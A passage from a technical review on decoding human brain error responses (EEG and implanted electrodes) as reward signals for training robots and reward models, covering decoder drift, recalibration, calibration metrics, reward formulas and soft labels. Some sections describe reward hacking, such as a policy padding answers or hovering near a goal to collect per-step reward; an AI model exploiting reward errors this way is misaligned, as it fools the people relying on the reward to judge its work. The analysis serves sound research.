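
$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(2a_i-1)\,d_i,$$

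so each person's vote has a weight of $2a_i-1$. Imagine that three people want a robot to take a wide path around a glass, and the decoder is right about them 60% of the time. Two others dislike the wide path, and the decoder is right about them 90% of the time. The three votes in favor add up to 0.6 and the two against to 1.6, so the robot learns to avoid the path that most people prefer.

Differences of this size are realistic. In the navigation study by Akinola and colleagues, the weights would range from 0.10 for the hardest person to decode to 0.50 for the easiest. They trained a separate guidance network for each participant, but a pooled reward would have given one person five times as much influence as another. In the hand-rehabilitation study by Roset and colleagues, the average weights would be 0.28 for people with spinal cord injuries and 0.38 for controls, so an injured person's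 judgment would count about three-quarters as much as a control's. The study was small and the difference may be chance, but the injured people are the users with the strongest claim to the technology.

Dividing each person's labels by their own weight would make the votes equal on average. It would also magnify the noise, so the person with a weight of 0.10 would have to provide 25 times as many labels as the person with 0.50 for their judgments to be estimated as precisely. The weights are also hard to measure. A test on 200 actions leaves a standard error of about 0.07 on a weight of 0.10, so the right multiplier could easily be anywhere from 6 to 33. Measuring the weights also requires labeled trials from each person, and a generic decoder was supposed to avoid that calibration.

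A generic decoder could reduce the inequality even when it doesn't raise average accuracy. In the study by Lopes-Dias and colleagues, it improved decoding for people who were hard to decode and worsened it for some who were easy, which would bring their weights closer together. The common research practice of excluding some participants would increase the inequality. Liu and colleagues describe screening out participants with unusually poor task performance or very noisy recordings as a normal step in preparing EEG data for pretraining, and Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues excluded a participant who had slept badly and was too tired to focus. Such exclusions are reasonable in a study of brain signals, but they would give those people no weight in a pooled reward.

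## Decoders that go out of date

A decoder that reads someone well today may misread the same person next month. The recording can change, for example because the electrodes have moved. The brain's response can change because the person is tired, bored or used to the robot's mistakes. The policy also changes as it learns, so the person sees behavior that the decoder's calibration data didn't cover.

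The best measurements of this drift come from paralyzed people who use electrodes implanted in the brain to move a cursor or write text, not from reward decoding. These devices decode what the person is trying to do, which the experimenters usually know because they set the target or the sentence. *Few-shot Algorithms for Consistent Neural Decoding (FALCON) Benchmark* (Karpowicz, Ye and colleagues, 2024) lists several causes of drift in implants: electrodes shift or stop working, the surrounding tissue reacts to them, and the brain itself changes. Scalp electrodes don't disturb brain tissue, but someone has to put the cap back on for every session.

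### Five years of recordings from one man

Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, analyzed 73 sessions recorded over five years from a man known as T5, who has a spinal cord injury. He had 192 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. He tried to move his hand as if pushing a joystick, and a linear decoder turned the neural activity into cursor movement. A standard model of the activity $x$ at one electrode is

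$$x = b_0 + a\cos(\theta_p - \theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the direction the person intends, $\theta_p$ is the direction that produces the most activity, $b_0$ is the baseline and $a$ is the strength of the effect.

When baselines shift, an old decoder adds a constant push to the cursor. Wilson and colleagues found that after one to two weeks, the median push was about 0.79 times the movement the user produces at full effort. A user who steers left at full effort against a rightward push of that size moves the cursor at about a fifth of its normal speed. If the push is upward instead, the cursor veers 38 degrees off course.

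Software can remove most of a constant shift in activity by subtracting the recent average. Changes in the preferred directions $\theta_p$ are harder to correct because the decoder needs new weights. The angle between two decoders was about 41 degrees when they were trained on different parts of the same session, and 71 degrees when they were trained on sessions one to two weeks apart. Over the same interval, the share of variation in the intended movement that the decoder explained ($R^2$) fell from 0.39 to 0.21, even though the researchers had subtracted the average activity.

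### Matching today's signals to an earlier day's

The obvious fix is to have the user move to known targets and retrain the decoder, but they can't use the device for anything else in the meantime. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to recalibrate without labels.

One approach is to align the signals. Factor analysis stabilization, the version that Wilson and colleagues studied most closely, finds the few patterns that account for most of each day's activity, then rotates the new day's patterns to match those of a reference day so that the old decoder can use them. The method doesn't require data on what the user was trying to do, but without that data it may choose the wrong rotation if the activity for all directions of movement forms something like a circle, which looks the same after any rotation.

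When drift between two sessions was moderate, alignment recovered about 90% of the performance that fresh labels would give, compared with 78% from correcting the averages alone. It failed when the decoder's weights had turned by more than about 90 degrees. Wilson and colleagues therefore tried splitting the problem into daily steps, using a simulated user whose neural tuning kept about 91% of its overlap from one day to the next. At that rate, about half the original overlap remains after a week and about a quarter after two.

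Daily steps helped, but their errors accumulated. Each day's map builds on the previous day's, so if each estimated rotation is off by a random 5 degrees, the typical error after $n$ days is $5\sqrt{n}$ degrees, or about 39 degrees after 60 days. The method never compares the result with what the user wants, so it cannot correct the accumulated error. When the researchers started from a decoder that was already at least 70 degrees off, alignment could at best avoid adding to the error, however much data it had.

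This result may not apply to every alignment method. *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics* (2025) presents NoMAD, which uses a recurrent neural network to model how activity unfolds over time instead of treating each moment separately. A sequence contains information about direction that a symmetrical cloud of points lacks. In recordings from monkeys' motor cortex, NoMAD kept decoding accurate for weeks to months without new labels. Wilson and colleagues didn't test NoMAD, and they suspect that human recordings are less stable than monkey recordings. *Neural Decoding as Cognitive Inference* (2026) takes a related approach, looking for relationships between mental states that persist as the signals drift. It reports better accuracy across sessions than existing models on speech recordings that span 208 days, but its scalp recordings span only eight days.

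### Guessing what the user was aiming at

The alternative is to guess the label. If a cursor wobbles across the screen but keeps heading for the top right corner, the user was probably aiming there. Wilson and colleagues built this reasoning into a hidden Markov model, which treats the target as an unknown location on a grid and uses the cursor's position and the decoder's output to estimate the probability of each location at each moment. The decoder then retrains as if the most likely target were the true one, giving more weight to moments when that target's probability is higher. Labels that one model produces to train another are called pseudo-labels.

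The table shows the average time the simulated user needed to reach a target after 60 days.

| Repair | Seconds per target |
|---|---|
| Original decoder, with only its speed adjusted | 9.57 |
| One alignment, straight back to day 0 | 8.58 |
| One round of target inference on day 60 | 7.91 |
| Alignment in daily steps | About twice the time with true targets |
| Target inference every day | 1.50 |
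| Retraining on the true targets every day | 1.54 |

Inferring the targets daily worked as well as having the true labels, and it also repaired the decoders that started 70 degrees off. But a single round on day 60 was hardly better than doing nothing, because by then the user had too little control for the cursor's path to reveal the target.

The simulation was favorable in that its drift was steady from day to day, while T5's real drift was uneven. When he tested the methods over a month, he needed 6.83 seconds per target with his original decoder on day 14 but only 3.61 on day 28, apparently because his neural activity had partly returned to its earlier pattern. Target inference still outperformed both the fixed decoder and alignment throughout. The test covered six sessions of a target task with one man, and it didn't repeat the comparison between the two daily methods, because alignment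 apparently mapped each session straight back to day 0. The evidence for everyday computer use comes only from recordings of a second man, T11, as he wrote emails, browsed the web and read e-books. Decoders retrained on his inferred targets performed nearly as well as one trained on known targets.

### A language model as the source of corrections

*Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2023), by Fan, Hahn and colleagues, describes CORP, a method they tested with T5 over 403 days. T5 tried to write sentences by hand, and a neural network turned his brain activity into probable letters. Language models then chose the most likely sentence. CORP retrained the network as if T5 had meant to write that sentence, mixing in older data to preserve what the network had already learned. Each update took about nine seconds.

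Over 15 roughly monthly sessions, T5 wrote with an average word accuracy of 93.84%. Without recalibration, about one word in four was wrong. In an analysis of the recorded data, the word error rate was 3.7% for CORP, 2.1% for retraining on the true sentences, and 23.0% for factor analysis alignment. Factor analysis alignment was practically no better than leaving the decoder unchanged, but this comparison also used alignment directly to day 0.

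Most of the benefit came from the language model. When Fan and colleagues removed it and retrained the network on its own uncorrected letters, the share of wrong letters rose from 4.8% to 19.2%. When they instead retrained the network on the true sentences with random mistakes added, its error rate rose almost in proportion to the number of mistakes. Pseudo-labels help when they contain information that the decoder's own output lacks. For handwriting, that information is which sentences are plausible English.

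### Why a watcher's decoder is harder to repair

With a cursor, the extra information comes from the user. Target inference failed on old recordings with large drift, yet it recovered from large errors in simulated live use. Wilson and colleagues attribute the difference to live users, who see the cursor go wrong and steer it back. These corrections bring the cursor to the intended target even when the decoder is poor, and the target can then be used to work out what the earlier signals meant. In a recording, the user can't respond to the decoder under test. No experiment has isolated this effect by blocking a user's corrections, but the explanation fits both results.

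A person passively watching a robot gives no such correction. If drift makes the decoder classify a watcher's error response as approval, the robot repeats the bad move. The watcher may well produce another error response, but it goes through the same faulty decoder. More repetitions don't reveal the misclassification, because the watcher does nothing that could be used to check the decoder's output.

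CORP's language model also has no obvious counterpart for judgments. A counterpart would have to capture which robot actions a person is likely to consider wrong, and a designer who knew that could write much of the reward by hand. Karpowicz and colleagues note that methods based on inferred labels have worked only for two-dimensional cursors and language. The five datasets in their benchmark cover monkey and human arm and hand movements, human handwriting and birdsong, so the benchmark doesn't test the decoding of judgments.

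A reward decoder that retrains on its own output without outside information can easily get worse. If 20% of actions are errors, and the decoder catches 70% of them but also flags 20% of the correct actions, then out of 100 actions it flags 14 real errors and 16 correct actions. More than half of the "error" examples in the next round of training would be responses to correct actions. This may partly explain why accuracy fell when Schönleitner and colleagues adapted a generic decoder to new people using its own guesses.

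There are exceptions. In *Invariance and variability in interaction error-related potentials and their consequences for classification*, Abu-Alqumsan, Kapeller and colleagues note that an interface's history can sometimes provide labels for ErrPs after the fact. If someone deletes a letter right after a spelling program types it, the letter was probably wrong. They also cite good results from unlabeled decoding in tasks that involve a sequence of moves. Such decoding is possible even when the person is only watching, if the goal is one of a few known positions. Each candidate goal implies a label for every move, and the true goal should be the one whose labels divide the brain recordings most cleanly into two groups. This needs a short list of possible goals, which isn't available when the question is how a person would like a robot to move around a wine glass.

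### How long error responses stay readable

The lack of a repair method would matter less if ErrPs barely drifted, and several results suggest that drift can be small. In *Error-Related EEG Potentials Generated During Simulated Brain–Computer Interaction* (Ferrez and Millán, 2008), five people steered a cursor with two keys while the program moved it the wrong way 20% of the time. A decoder trained on one day's data recognized 79% of errors and 83.5% of correct moves about three months later, compared with just over 82% of each for decoders trained and tested on the same day.

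Those participants were steering, whereas Chavarriaga and Millán (2010), in *Learning from EEG Error-related Potentials in Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, studied people who only monitored a moving cursor, which is closer to watching a robot. The paper describes the signals as stable over periods from 50 to more than 600 days. But its decoder was weaker, recognizing 75.8% of errors and 63.2% of correct decisions. By the formula for combining misses and false alarms, that leaves 0.39 of the signal, compared with 0.63 for Ferrez and Millán's three-month-old decoder. The public version of the dataset also contains only six participants with two sessions each, according to *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials*.

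Abu-Alqumsan and colleagues found a larger loss. Five of their participants repeated at least one experiment 3 to 47 days later. The average difference between their responses to errors and to correct actions looked much the same each time. But decoders trained on an earlier session and tested on a later one had an average normalized mutual information of 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.32 for decoders trained and tested within the later session. If errors and correct actions were equally common, and each decoder identified both equally well, these scores would correspond to accuracies of roughly 75% and 82%. Learning a reward from the older decoder's labels would then take about 1.6 times as much data as learning it from the newer decoder's.

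A decoder can become less accurate even when the average response is stable, because it also relies on the pattern of background activity. Suppose one electrode picks up the error response plus background, and its neighbor picks up only the background. Subtracting the neighbor's signal leaves a clean response. If the background at the neighbor has doubled a week later, the same subtraction leaves as much background as not subtracting at all, even though the error response hasn't changed. Abu-Alqumsan and colleagues think shifts like this probably caused the drop.

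Some of the drop may be due to smaller training sets rather than time, because many of the first sessions were short and the older decoders often had less training data than the ones they were compared with. But this can't explain every case, since one participant's score fell from 0.37 to 0.19 in five days, between two sessions of almost equal length. Another's fell only from 0.46 to 0.43 over 30 days. With such uneven losses, a fixed recalibration schedule would be too frequent for some people and too late for others.

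The amount of training data may also explain why Ferrez and Millán's decoders aged better. Those decoders were trained on about 750 trials from the first day, while most of the older decoders in the other study had between 125 and 350. Ferrez and Millán also used two electrodes instead of five, which gave the decoders fewer background patterns to depend on.

### Boredom and habituation

Two short sessions months apart don't test the same thing as many hours of watching. Ferrez and Millán's participants worked in three-minute blocks for about half an hour a day. At that rate, the 139 hours of watching that a training run like Kim, Shin and Jang's would require would take about nine months. Ferrez and Millán had also replaced an earlier version of the task, partly to keep people from getting used to one of the stimuli, so their result is weak evidence of what happens when a watcher does get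 used to them.

There is little direct evidence on long sessions. Poole and Lee list repeatedly triggering ErrPs as one suspected cause of their variation. *Detection of Error-Related Potentials in Stroke Patients from EEG* warns that shifts in attention and fatigue can make even same-day calibration data unrepresentative, perhaps more so in people with neurological conditions such as stroke.

ErrPs could fade as a mistake becomes familiar. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe growing evidence that ErrPs reflect a gap between the outcome a person expected and the one that occurred. Suppose that each time a robot makes the same mistake, the watcher's expectation shifts enough to close a tenth of the remaining gap. After ten repetitions the gap would be 35% of its original size, and after 20 it would be 12%. The actual rate is unknown, and the response probably doesn't fade completely. In experiments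 where 40% or 50% of actions were errors, ErrPs were smaller but kept a similar shape, so they can't be a reaction to surprise alone.

Even partial habituation would be easy to mistake for progress. Suppose a policy makes errors in 30% of its actions, and a decoder gives a reward of 1 for "correct" and 0 for "error" but wrongly flags 20% of good actions. If the decoder misses 30% of errors, the average reward is 0.65. If the watcher loses interest and the decoder misses 60% of errors, the average reward rises to 0.74, although the policy hasn't improved. Meanwhile, the difference in average reward between good and bad actions shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2, so distinguishing them takes about six times as much data.

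### A moving policy

A policy that does improve also makes the decoder's calibration data out of date, because the policy's error rate falls. Experimenters usually calibrate at a controlled error rate of about 20% to 30%, according to *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*. A policy that starts at random makes more errors than that, and a well-trained one makes far fewer. Rarer errors tend to produce larger responses, which could partly offset habituation, but they also make the decoder's probabilities wrong.

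What errors look like may matter more to a decoder than how often they occur. Abu-Alqumsan and colleagues had the same people do two tasks in which a program guessed the item they had selected. The tasks had similar error rates but showed the guess differently on the screen, which changed the mental work needed to judge it. Decoders scored 0.29 and 0.39 on the task they were trained on, but about 0.05 on the other. Switching tasks lowered the score by more than half, whereas days or weeks between sessions had lowered it by less than half. A robot that progresses from wild swings to slightly awkward grasps could change the watcher's task in a similar way. Recalibrating the decoder at the start of each day wouldn't help if the calibration movements still resembled the wild swings.

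The person's judgment can shift as well, even if the decoder reads it perfectly. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that whether trainers reward or punish an action depends on how the learner currently behaves. They model the feedback as an advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the policy would do in the same situation:

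$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,Q(s,a').$$

Suppose a move puts a robot on a route that reaches its goal in 14 steps. When the robot typically needs 20 steps, the move is worth +6 and a person praises it. Once the robot typically needs only 10, the same move is worth −4 and the person criticizes it. If ErrPs reflect the gap between expected and actual outcomes, they may shift in the same way, though this is inferred from the theory of these signals, not measured.

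MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, uses each piece of feedback to update the policy that prompted it, so a change in the trainer's standard does no harm. A stack with a reward model stores and reuses labels. If half the labels for the 14-step route came from early in training and half from late, the reward model would learn a score of about +1 and keep mildly rewarding a route that the person now considers a mistake.

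## Turning a decoder's probability into a reward

Designers usually treat a decoder's output $p$ as the probability that an action was an error and turn it into a reward with a one-line formula. But $p$ may not match how often errors occur, and the formula may reward things nobody intended, such as making an episode last longer.

### Calibration is separate from accuracy

A decoder is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies: of the actions it gives $p=0.8$, 80% should be errors. To check this, researchers sort predictions into bins and plot the share of errors in each bin against the average prediction. The result is a reliability curve, which follows the diagonal for a calibrated decoder. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the gaps:

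$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \bar y_m-\bar p_m\rvert.$$

Here bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ actions, $\bar y_m$ is the share of those $n_m$ actions that were errors, and $\bar p_m$ is their average prediction. The Brier score is the average of $(y-p)^2$ over all actions, where $y$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct action.

Suppose a decoder gives an error probability of $p=0.8$ to 100 actions, of which 60 are errors, and $p=0.2$ to another 100, of which 20 are errors. The first bin is off by 0.2 and the second is exact, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.1. With a cutoff at 0.5, the decoder is right 70% of the time. Changing every 0.8 to 0.6 would bring the ECE to zero, but accuracy would still be 70%. A decoder that did not use the EEG and always output 0.4, the overall share of errors, would also have an ECE of zero.

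The Brier score does penalize such a decoder. Davis (2026), in *Bayesian Complete-Pooling in Cross-Subject Classification for Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram*, uses a standard way to split the score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the bins' error rates differ from the overall rate, and uncertainty depends only on the overall rate. The decoder in the example scores $0.02-0.04+0.24=0.22$, and the constant decoder scores 0.24 because its reliability and resolution terms are both zero.

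### Temperature scaling and new people

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides the difference between a decoder's "error" and "correct" scores, $z_1$ and $z_0$, by a temperature $T$:

$$p_T=\sigma\!\left(\frac{z_1-z_0}{T}\right).$$

A temperature above 1 moves every probability toward 0.5. Researchers choose the temperature that minimizes the loss on labeled data held back from training. The order of the predictions doesn't change, and neither does accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5.

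A temperature fitted on old data is right for new data only if a given score difference corresponds to the same probability of an error in both. Without scaling, a score difference of 2 gives $p=0.88$. If 73% of recordings with that score difference are errors in the people used for fitting, the right temperature is 2. For a new person with weaker brain responses, the share might be 60%, which would require a temperature of about 5. For someone with very clear responses, it might be 88%, in which case the decoder would be well calibrated without scaling and a temperature of 2 would make it underconfident.

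*GRAFT-EEG* (2026) fitted a temperature only on the original datasets for decoders that distinguish imagined movements. This lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) on five new datasets from 0.062 to 0.047, but calibration worsened on two of the five by every measure reported. Balanced accuracy stayed at 60.9%, so the decoders were often wrong even though they were fairly well calibrated.

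Other decoders are both inaccurate and overconfident. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (2025) reports two decoders that were right about 58% of the time on validation data. On test data, one of them, EEGNet, fell to 46% accuracy with an ECE of 0.22, and the other fell to 30% with an ECE of 0.41. If the second decoder was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 71%.

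Davis tested whether a better statistical treatment of uncertainty would help decoders on people left out of training. Using 20 datasets of imagined hand movements, Davis compared six standard decoders with Bayesian versions, which average over many plausible settings of the classifier's weights instead of using the single best fit. The Bayesian versions made slightly less confident predictions, which Davis takes as a sign that the standard ones were overconfident. But the reliability term improved by only 0.0015, and that gain was no longer statistically significant without six datasets where the fitting procedure had raised warnings. The Brier score didn't improve significantly. Averaging over weights accounts for uncertainty about the average person in the training data, but not for how a new person may differ from that average.

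These studies decoded imagined movements or intended commands, so they are only indirect evidence about ErrP decoders.

### Four reward formulas

The table shows the rewards four formulas assign to the same decoder output. The threshold version gives +1 below 0.5 and −1 above it, as in the robot-arm experiment by Iturrate and colleagues.

| Decoder's $p$ | $1-p$ | $0.5-p$ | Threshold | Log-odds, $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$ |
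|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 | +1 | 4.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | +1 | 2.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | +1 | 0.41 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −1 | −0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −1 | −2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.49 | −1 | −4.60 |

The first two formulas differ only by a constant. If the decoder is calibrated, $1-p$ is the expected value, given the recording, of a reward that is 1 for correct actions and 0 for errors. It reflects the probability of an error but not its severity, so a minor mistake that everyone notices can lower the reward more than a serious one that produces a weak response.

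A threshold discards the decoder's confidence. Suppose half of all actions are errors, and a calibrated decoder outputs 0.05, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.95 equally often. With a threshold of 0.5, the decoder is right 75% of the time. If the experimenter uses the probability $p$ itself, they need about half as many labels to distinguish good actions from bad ones equally clearly, because the two uncertain outputs count less than the two confident ones.

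A designer can also give no reward when the decoder is unsure. In *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG* (2025), decoders identified which of 13 items a person was speaking with 70.9% accuracy overall and 87.0% accuracy on the half of the trials where they were most confident. But if a robot's smooth errors produce weaker responses than its abrupt ones, the trials skipped as uncertain will contain most of the smooth errors, and the policy will learn little about them.

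Log-odds are useful for combining several recordings of reactions to the same action, because the evidence from each one adds up if the recordings are independent given whether the action was an error. But log-odds have no upper limit, so a few overconfident outputs can dominate the total. Moving from $p=0.99$ to $p=0.999$ changes $1-p$ by less than 0.01 but changes the log-odds reward by 2.3. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds reward by $T$, which is the same as giving the decoder less weight.

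### A payment for every step

If $p$ is the decoder's probability that an action was an error, the choice between $1-p$ and $0.5-p$ as the reward can matter more than the decoder's accuracy. Under $1-p$, even an action that was almost certainly an error earns a small positive reward, so the policy gains reward for every step the episode continues. Subtracting 0.5 removes this per-step bonus only if $p$ averages 0.5.

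If the decoder's error probability $p$ averages 0.4 whatever the policy does, a reward of $0.5-p$ averages 0.1 per step. At the weight of 0.3 that worked best for Kim, Shin and Jang, this adds up to 30 points over 1,000 steps. Better calibration would not remove this bonus. About 35% of the head turns in the original recordings were errors, so a calibrated decoder that received those head turns in order would average $p=0.35$, and the bonus would be 45 points.

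Whether a constant reward at each step changes the best policy depends on when episodes end. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, a constant of 0.03 per step adds 30 points to every policy's total, so their ranking stays the same. If the episode ends when the robot succeeds, a robot that finishes at step 200 gives up the remaining 24 points. Unless the reward for success exceeds 24 points, the robot scores higher by hovering near the goal until time runs out. These totals ignore discounting. With $\gamma=0.99$, the constant is worth at most 3 points, which could still exceed a small reward for success. A negative constant can instead make failing early the better strategy, as in the CartPole example.

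Training in Kim's thesis took 150,000 steps, which equals 150 episodes of 1,000 steps, so episodes evidently didn't end early. The constant in $1-p$ therefore didn't change which policy was best, but it may still have affected learning. In a table of values that starts at zero, any positive reward makes the first move tried look better than untried moves, even if the first move was an error.

Some training algorithms remove constants automatically. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, samples several answers to a prompt and gives answer $i$ the advantage

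$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Adding 5 to every reward raises $\mu$ by 5 and leaves $A_i$ unchanged. But if a designer adds a constant at every step and the answers differ in length, longer answers receive more of it and the effect no longer cancels.

### Fewer errors change what a flag means

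Calibration also depends on how often the policy makes errors. Suppose a decoder flags 70% of errors and 30% of correct actions. If $\pi$ is the share of actions that are errors, the probability that a flagged action is an error is

$$\frac{0.7\,\pi}{0.7\,\pi+0.3\,(1-\pi)}.$$

The decoder's error flag is correct 70% of the time when half of all actions are errors, 37% when 20% are errors, and 11% when 5% are errors. As the policy improves and makes fewer errors, a fixed decoder therefore becomes miscalibrated, even if the person's brain responses and the decoder's two detection rates stay the same.

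If this decoder outputs 0.7 for a flag and 0.3 otherwise, it is perfectly calibrated at an error rate of 50%. At 5%, its ECE is 0.38. Its Brier score is 0.21 at both rates, but at 5% a decoder that always output 0.05, regardless of the EEG, would do better, with a Brier score of 0.05. Temperature scaling can't fully correct the probabilities at 5%, because 0.7 should become 0.11 and temperature scaling never moves a probability across 0.5.

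In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in a reward model that judges whether a coding agent has solved a software problem. They kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts. With two successes per failure, the model's ECE was 0.08 and its AUC was 0.81. With one success per eight failures, the ECE rose to 0.35, while the AUC fell only to 0.78. The second model had learned from data in which 11% of attempts succeeded, but the agent it judged solved about 52% of the problems. The ECE didn't rise at every step, since it was lower at a ratio of one to four than at one to two.

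This loss of calibration is less harmful than it looks for a policy trained directly on $p$. The decoder in the example outputs an average of 0.58 for errors and 0.42 for correct actions. This gap of 0.16 is the same at any error rate, so $p$ still separates errors from correct actions on average. Perfect recalibration would shrink the gap, and with it the penalty for an error, as errors became rarer. At an error rate of 5%, the recalibrated outputs would be 0.11 and 0.02, and the averages for errors and correct actions would differ by 0.035.

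The probability combines two things: what this recording shows, and how common errors are. A reward needs only the first. If the decoder was calibrated on data with error rate $\pi_0$, a designer can remove the second by using

$$r=\log\frac{1-p}{p}-\log\frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}.$$

The result is the log of how much more likely the recording is after a correct action than after an error. It doesn't depend on the policy's current error rate, as long as the brain responses stay the same. Calibrated probabilities are still needed for other decisions, such as when to stop the robot or ask the person.

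### Soft labels for a second model

A decoder can give a reward model hard labels, which are 0 or 1, or soft labels, which are the probabilities themselves. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that ordinary Bradley–Terry training treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same hard label, which harms calibration. They recommend training with the Brier score to preserve the difference. The logarithmic loss can also preserve it if it receives soft labels, so the harm comes from rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1.

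*Constitutional AI* (2022) is an early example of soft labels from a labeling model. Researchers gave a language model a conversation, two possible replies and a written principle, and asked which reply was less harmful. They used the model's probabilities for options A and B as labels to train a preference model, which then supplied the reward. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones, and the paper attributes this to the soft labels being fairly well calibrated.

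When the labeling model reasoned step by step before choosing, the probabilities became less useful. The reasoning usually contained an explicit choice, so the final probability was almost always close to 0 or 1. The researchers clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. A range of 20–80% helped slightly and 40–60% helped more, so they used 40–60% for the main results. Without clamping, the trained policies gave more extreme responses. The researchers described these comparisons as qualitative and gave no scores for them.

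Clamping limits how far training pushes the two reward scores apart. For a soft label $q$, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the scores differ by $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. This difference is 4.6 for a label of 99%, 1.4 for 80% and 0.4 for 60%, while a label of 100% pushes the scores apart without limit. Since nearly all the step-by-step labels were close to 0 or 1, clamping must have turned most of them into 40% or 60%, which preserved the model's choice but removed almost all of its confidence.

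Clamping is therefore not the same as calibration, since a label of 60% was underconfident if the labeling model was right 80% of the time. The benefit more likely came from smaller score gaps, which made the penalty for moving away from the starting policy more restrictive.

Miscalibrated soft labels can also reverse a ranking. A second model trained on soft labels learns their average for each kind of action. Suppose a person objects to 45% of a robot's wide turns, and every recording of a wide turn gives $p=0.45$. The person objects to 40% of its slow turns, and half of those recordings give $p=0.1$ and half give $p=0.7$. The average is 0.45 for wide turns and 0.40 for slow turns, so slow turns correctly score better.

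Now suppose the decoder is overconfident and triples all its log-odds. This doesn't change the order of the individual recordings, the accuracy or the AUC. But the average probability is now 0.35 for wide turns and 0.46 for slow ones, so the second model learns to prefer wide turns. Using a threshold of 0.5 leads to the same mistake, because it flags none of the wide turns and half of the slow ones.

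An alternative to the decoder's own confidence is its measured accuracy. *Online Adaptation via Dual-Stage Alignment and Self-Supervision for Fast-Calibration Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) sets the probability of the predicted class to the decoder's accuracy on validation data. This prevents extreme labels but gives clear and ambiguous recordings the same probability. It also carries the validation accuracy over to new settings, so a decoder that was right 80% of the time in validation but is right 60% of the time for a new user would still produce labels of 80%.

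### How well calibrated reward models are

Researchers have measured calibration more often for language-model reward models than for error decoders. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty on a benchmark of answer pairs with known preferences. All of them had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 at the two model sizes examined most closely. These low values are partly due to selection, because the researchers first discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 on other data. *RewardUQ* attributes the shrinking gains from larger models to overconfidence, although the smaller models were also slightly overconfident in their most certain predictions.

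Accuracy and calibration often improve together. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a baseline model had an accuracy of 69.6% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 26.7%. A version trained to predict a distribution over quality ratings had an accuracy of 81.0% and an ECE of 10.6%, and a further refined version had 90.9% and 5.2%. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) finds the same tendency among existing reward models, but the correlation is imperfect, so a model with high accuracy can still give unreliable probabilities.

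Shum and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that this matters for training. Two early versions of their reward model were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, raising the share of solved problems by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When used as the reward, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The one that caused the collapse had about three times the calibration error, but its AUC was also 0.095 lower. In a later comparison on four sets of coding tasks, agents trained with a poorly calibrated reward model solved 10% to 21% of the tasks, while agents trained with the final model solved 19% to 33%.

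Neither comparison isolates the effect of calibration. The poorly calibrated model in the later test was trained on 5,000 examples, against about 100,000 for the final model, and was also worse at ranking attempts. A cleaner test would apply a wrong temperature to the final model's scores, which would worsen their calibration without changing their order.

Shum and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that if the reward model is calibrated, its errors don't bias the policy's updates on average. Calibration as measured by the ECE doesn't guarantee this. If half of all attempts succeed, a model that gives every attempt a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but provides no training signal. To avoid bias, the scores must match the success rate for each kind of attempt the policy can make, which is a much stronger requirement.

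A reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty, so that training relies less on doubtful scores. Hahami and colleagues derive a penalty for this. If the reward has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and follows a normal distribution, the cautious reward is

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty. With $\beta=0.1$, a standard deviation of 0.4 costs 0.8 points. A model that understated it as 0.2 would subtract only 0.2 points, so the penalty is weakest where the model is most overconfident. The result is a derivation, without training experiments.

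*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem in GRPO. In its example, a reward model scores a useful short answer 8 and a padded, repetitive one 20. The high score raises the group's average to 9, so the useful answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one gets +1.66. The paper's method estimates a range for each score and multiplies the advantage by a weight that approaches zero as the range widens.

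The uncertainty estimates identified more reliable scores. On one dataset of rated answers, the mean squared error was 0.39 for the half of the answers the model was most certain about, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary reward model on a random half. The best competing method reached 0.40. Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model, but their experiments measure only how well the method predicts ratings in existing datasets. The calibration data came from the same distribution as the training data, and they warn that the estimates may become unreliable if the policy's answers move far from that distribution.

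## Optimizing a policy against learned proxies

A reward model can be accurate on nearly every output in its test set and still ruin a policy, because training searches for outputs with high scores rather than sampling at random. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

### How selection makes rare errors common

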